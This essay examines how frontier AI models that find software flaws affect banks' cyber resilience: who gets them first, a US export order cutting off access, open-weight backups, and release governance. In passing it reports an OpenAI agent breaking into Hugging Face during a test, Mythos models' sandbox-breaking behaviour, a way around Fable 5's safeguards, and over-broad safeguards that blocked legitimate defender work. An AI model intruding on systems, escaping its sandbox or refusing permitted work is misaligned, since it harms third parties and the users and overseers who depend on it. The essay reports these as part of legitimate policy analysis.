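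A firm can run on two clouds at once. Form3 does, and says its design keeps payments moving when one provider fails, but it provides a narrow range of services. An ordinary bank may have hundreds of programs, many built around one provider's own databases and security tools. To use two clouds, it would have to rewrite those programs, keep two copies of its data in sync, and train staff on both systems. EU law will at least make moving cheaper, because from January 2027 it bans cloud providers from charging customers to switch.

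The second provider may also lack spare capacity. Suppose eight of the 20 banks use cloud A, eight use B and four use C. If A fails and all its banks move, B and C have to serve 20 banks instead of 12, or two-thirds more. With 20% spare capacity, they could take on only about two of the eight. Paying to reserve enough capacity would solve this, but the machines would sit idle almost all the time.

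A narrower requirement, to move only urgent payments, looks more practical. If these payments needed 5% of each bank's usual computing, the total for A's eight banks would be less than half of one bank's normal load, which B and C could handle easily. As with a stand-in facility, the emergency service would have to run on different software from the service that had failed.

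## Who should have the strongest models, and how should they be released?

Overseeing an AI company as a supplier gives financial regulators almost no say over who else uses its models. This matters because a model that finds flaws helps whoever gets it first. Suppose a model needs one day to find a flaw in the example bank's payment program and write an exploit, and the bank then needs 12 days to install a fix. If the bank and an attacker get the model on the same morning, the bank is exposed for 12 days. If the bank gets it two weeks earlier, it installs the fix before the attacker starts looking. Releasing the model to everyone at the same time therefore favours attackers at first.

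### Defenders first, everyone at once, or nobody yet?

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements want defenders to get frontier models before attackers do. Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Mythos moment?* that a defender has to protect every system all the time, while an attacker needs only one way in. Making vulnerabilities easier to find can therefore help attackers more than defenders, even if both adopt the models equally fast.

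Giving a short list of defenders access to the strongest models can protect many others if the list starts with companies that write widely used software. When Mozilla fixes Firefox, every Firefox user gets the fix. But Mozilla won't search for flaws in the payment program that the example bank wrote for itself, so the bank needs its own access to the models or a supplier that has access.

Restricting a model to defenders works only if they keep it secure and fix vulnerabilities before attackers get a similar model, which may not take long. GPT-5.5 came out within weeks of Mythos Preview and passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level hacking tasks, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview. Anyone could use GPT-5.5, with its safeguards, while Mythos Preview was still restricted.

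The best argument for wide access is that nobody can list in advance everyone who will need the model to fix software. A two-person company may maintain a program that 20 banks run. In June, security experts and executives wrote in an open letter that coders and security teams needed AI to fix flaws "faster than our adversaries", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Works to Strike Deal With White House on Mythos Ban* (2026). The argument is convincing if attackers already have an equally good model, because a restriction then handicaps only defenders. If the new model is far better than what attackers have, the argument depends on safeguards that stop most attackers without hindering defenders.

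The case for delaying release is that repairs take time. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that developers may have to slow down to give society time to "harden". Altman was speaking after an OpenAI agent had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slowing AI progress so that work on preventing harm could keep up. Delay helps only if firms use the time and competitors don't release something similar in the meantime. It also prevents defenders from using the model.

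Developers can combine the first and third options by letting defenders use a model while everyone else waits. Anthropic did this in April.

### Which banks got in, and which didn't?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners and about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic named. Bank of America was also testing the model, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive told analysts his bank had permission to use it, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*.

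OpenAI had a similar scheme called Daybreak. These schemes let selected financial institutions, technology and security companies, and governments use the restricted models to find and fix flaws. The ESRB notes that some developers limited access severely, while others offered it in tiers.

European banks had to wait for access to Mythos. Starling Insights reports that in April, senior banking and regulatory sources knew of no European financial institution that had it. Late that month, Reuters (2026) quoted a source who expected European banks to get it within days or weeks, after security checks. On 19 May, Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) reported that they were still waiting. By then, the first American banks had had up to six weeks to search their systems with it.

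Several European supervisors were fairly relaxed at first and relied on their existing rules, though the ECB asked banks how prepared they were. Concern grew as the wait went on. *Banks worried* reports that Michael Theurer of the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank, warned that firms without the technology could come to depend on state help. Britain was better placed because AISI had itself tested the model, so the authorities could at least tell banks what the model could do.

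Advice from Singapore and Australia focused on preparing for attacks, and a bank can follow most of it without access to Mythos. Asian authorities that belong to the FSB were also among those Anthropic agreed to brief. Supervisors can use a briefing to decide what to ask banks, but not to find the flaws in a bank's code.

### The evening everyone lost access

In early June, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, which is the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5, with safeguards against misuse. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It disabled both models for every customer that evening, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

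Seers described the policy as restricting Mythos "at one point to only US nationals". The order did limit access to US nationals, but American customers lost the two new models too. Older Claude models kept working. Constantin (2026) reports in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* that some early testers, including the technology company Cisco and the security firm Dragos, could still use the earlier Mythos Preview, while the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost its access.

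Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way around Fable 5's safeguards, though the government had given it no specific details. It had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which it said other public models could also find. Its account is self-interested. The order was the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model, according to National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. By 28 June the government had allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5, PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gets Greenlight From US to Restore Mythos Access* (2026) reports.

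Losing Fable 5 was like a supplier outage for banks, since every customer lost the same tool on the same evening. A bank that used it to sort newly found flaws would have needed another model by Monday. The National Law Review advises companies to check which of their internal tools call such models automatically. A tested fallback from another developer would help, but a later order could cover that model too if it is American.

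### How access stands in December 2026

Access is now much wider than in the spring. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes Anthropic's current terms, which appear in the first three rows.

| Model | Who can use it | Main restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | The public | Blocks exploit writing and penetration testing; an older model answers instead |
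| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Organisations that pass Anthropic's vetting | They must apply |
| Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security | Anthropic's enterprise customers, even without that vetting | Use is through a product that scans code and tracks repairs |
| GPT-6 Astra | The public | Safeguards refuse most hacking requests |
| GLM-5.3 | Anyone able to download and run it | Safeguards that users can often remove |

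Fable's restrictions can frustrate defenders. A bank may want to write an exploit and test it on an isolated copy of its own system, to prove a flaw is dangerous before spending a weekend fixing it. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 blocks about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than its predecessor and that the safeguards are just as robust. If that is right, some of the old blocks inconvenienced users without making anyone safer.

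Claude Security looks like the most promising arrangement for small banks and their suppliers, because customers can have their own code searched without getting a general-purpose hacking tool. But easier access doesn't solve a small supplier's shortage of engineers.

### Why does Europe worry about depending on foreign models?

The order of 12 June came less than two weeks before the ESRB adopted its warning. The ESRB compared the restriction with existing limits on trade in advanced semiconductors and rare earth minerals. It thought governments might permanently treat these models as dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Export controls could then extend even to academic research. A government could also make its developers withhold their best features from foreigners. European banks would then be easier to attack than their competitors, and they couldn't fix that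 by spending more on security.

The main remedy in the ESRB's *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026) is for the EU to build up its "capacity, expertise and strategic autonomy". The ESRB also called for a coordinated response from AI developers, software and security companies, open-source maintainers, banks and authorities. It suggested extending existing industry schemes so that firms could use the models together, which would help small banks that can't afford their own specialists.

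The ESRB mentions the EU's AI Act as another possible route. The Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market wherever their developers are based, and it places extra duties on developers whose models pose systemic risk. It can make developers reduce the risks of models they sell in Europe, but it can't override an American export order or force a developer to sell a model in Europe.

A European frontier model would protect European banks against losing access to American ones, but building it would take years and a great deal of money. Until then, a bank could keep a strong open-weight model on its own machines, where no foreign government can switch it off. One candidate is GLM-5.3, which has a Chinese developer, so the bank would still depend on a foreign company for the next version. The bank should test the model on an isolated network first. If the bank lost its American model,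 having this backup would be far better than having none.

### How long does a head start last?

GLM-5.3, the open-weight model that Europe's banks could use as a backup, is equally available to criminals. Zhipu AI released it about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and Epoch AI puts the usual lag in cyber ability at six to seven months. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it. Restricting a closed model therefore only delays criminals' access to similar abilities, and the delay helps only to the extent that firms fix their systems in that time.

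Other estimates are similarly short. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* that, by most assessments, China already has models with comparable hacking abilities or will have them in slightly under a year. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that assumptions about cyber risk could become outdated in "months, not years", according to CyberScoop.

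Defenders can find many flaws during a head start. Between April and July, some members of Anthropic's restricted-access programme reported at least 129,000 verified flaws in total. The consultancy Booz Allen said that one of its analysts had used Mythos Preview to review eight working systems in 12 days, a job that used to take a larger team months. unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reports both figures and adds that Anthropic hasn't published how serious the flaws were or how many have been fixed. Without that information, outsiders can't tell how much the head start improved security.

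Suppose the example bank gets a restricted model six months before attackers get an equivalent. It has 200 systems, and three analysts each work at Booz Allen's pace, so they finish searching for flaws in 100 days. They confirm ten serious flaws in each system, or 2,000 altogether. The bank can install 200 fixes a month on top of its usual patches, so it fixes 1,200 before the attackers catch up.

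The order of repairs matters a lot. Suppose 60 of the systems, containing 600 of the flaws, face the internet or handle payments.

| How the bank uses its head start | Flaws fixed | Flaws left in the 60 most exposed systems |
|---|---|---|
| Six months, most exposed systems first | 1,200 | None |
| Six months, systems in random order | 1,200 | About 240 |
| Access two months late, most exposed first | 800 | None |
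| Access four months late, most exposed first | 400 | 200 |

In this example, a bank that gets the model two months late but starts in the right place ends up with safer payment systems than one that starts on time but works in random order. A four-month delay removes most of that advantage.

Before the search is finished, the bank can isolate systems that it won't manage to repair, make an offline copy of its account data and practise a rebuild. It should also report flaws in bought software to the suppliers in the first weeks, because their patches may take months.

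Banks also have to repeat the search. Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, said that each round of searching Firefox with newer Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs, yet Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1. A bank that fixes the flaws it finds with this year's model will probably find more with next year's.

### Who decides whether a model is ready?

Bailey wrote in his August letter that many jurisdictions had no protocols for managing the development, release and deployment of advanced models, and he called safe release a priority for both financial stability and economic growth, according to Wealth Professional. A protocol could settle in advance who tests a model, what result would delay its release, which defenders get it first and how a developer can appeal.

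In the United States, President Trump's executive order asks developers to voluntarily share models with advanced hacking abilities with the government up to 30 days before other partners get them (Gold, 2026, *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model*). Days after Fable 5's release, the government used export controls instead. Anthropic said that it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process would also give banks some warning before they lost a tool they rely on.

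Financial regulators can't run this process themselves, because none of the bodies that issued this year's warnings can license, delay or withdraw a model. The American order came from the Commerce Department, and in the EU the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The FSB (2026) said it was looking at what steps it could take "within its mandate and expertise", which suggests it knows it can do little directly.

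Regulators have a few indirect options. They can ask banks what they would do if a model suddenly became unavailable. They can also tell governments which systems the economy can't do without, so that the operators of those systems are among the first to get a new model. Aldasoro and colleagues suggest encouraging operators of important market infrastructures to help test new models before release. A payment operator could then learn that a model can break systems like its own while there is still time to fix them. Supervisors would need more expertise to use the results well, since a study cited in *Banks worried* found that they were well behind the firms they oversee in adopting AI.

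When the Bank of England published its November report, Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially with China, on testing models before and after release, according to Milliken and Seers. Testing after release is useful because a model can improve without getting a new name, as Mythos Preview did in the spring. If a later test of a closed model reveals problems, the developer can tighten its safeguards or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, only testing before release can keep it from attackers.

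This is the strongest reason to include China, whose companies make the best open-weight models. An agreement among the G7 alone would not have covered GLM-5.3, which anyone in a G7 country can download.

It would be hard to get Washington and Beijing to share the details of what their models can break. They might agree to run the same tests on simulated networks and exchange only the scores. The two countries already have some contact, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. But a hotline deals with incidents that have already happened, and neither country has agreed to hold back a model because the other is worried about it.

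### What does Anthropic's pause mean for defenders?

In the same essay, published on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 remain available. On the same day, Anthropic opened Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams in the American public sector, according to *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders* (2026). Because the pause covers only general release, the company could still give its next model to vetted defenders before releasing it to the public.

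Anthropic has also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, partly to better protect its models against theft. No incident prompted the delay, and the company may extend it. In a separate trial, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that security and safety work can continue during the wait, so it needn't slow defensive research.

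If vetted defenders get a new model in March and the public gets it in May, the release pause gives them two extra months. A six-week training delay instead gives everyone more time to fix the flaws that today's models can find, but it also lets competitors narrow the gap. If open-weight developers are normally six months behind and don't slow down, they would be only four and a half months behind after the delay. They may slow down a little, because some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones and would have to wait for those outputs.

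Neither measure stops an attacker from using another company's model. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), writing for the group, argues that a domestic slowdown is too short without international coordination because the American lead over China is small. The group is mainly worried about superintelligent AI that people can't control, but such a slowdown would also be too short for a bank with 800 flaws left to fix.

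Amodei wants the law to go further than Anthropic's voluntary steps. The proposal would have a government body or approved auditors test frontier models, and would let the authorities block a model's release, or even its training and use inside the company, if the risk to society was unacceptable. Such a law could give defenders a more dependable head start than one company's promise could. But without an exemption for vetted defenders, a block could take a model away from banks along with everyone else, as the American order did in June.
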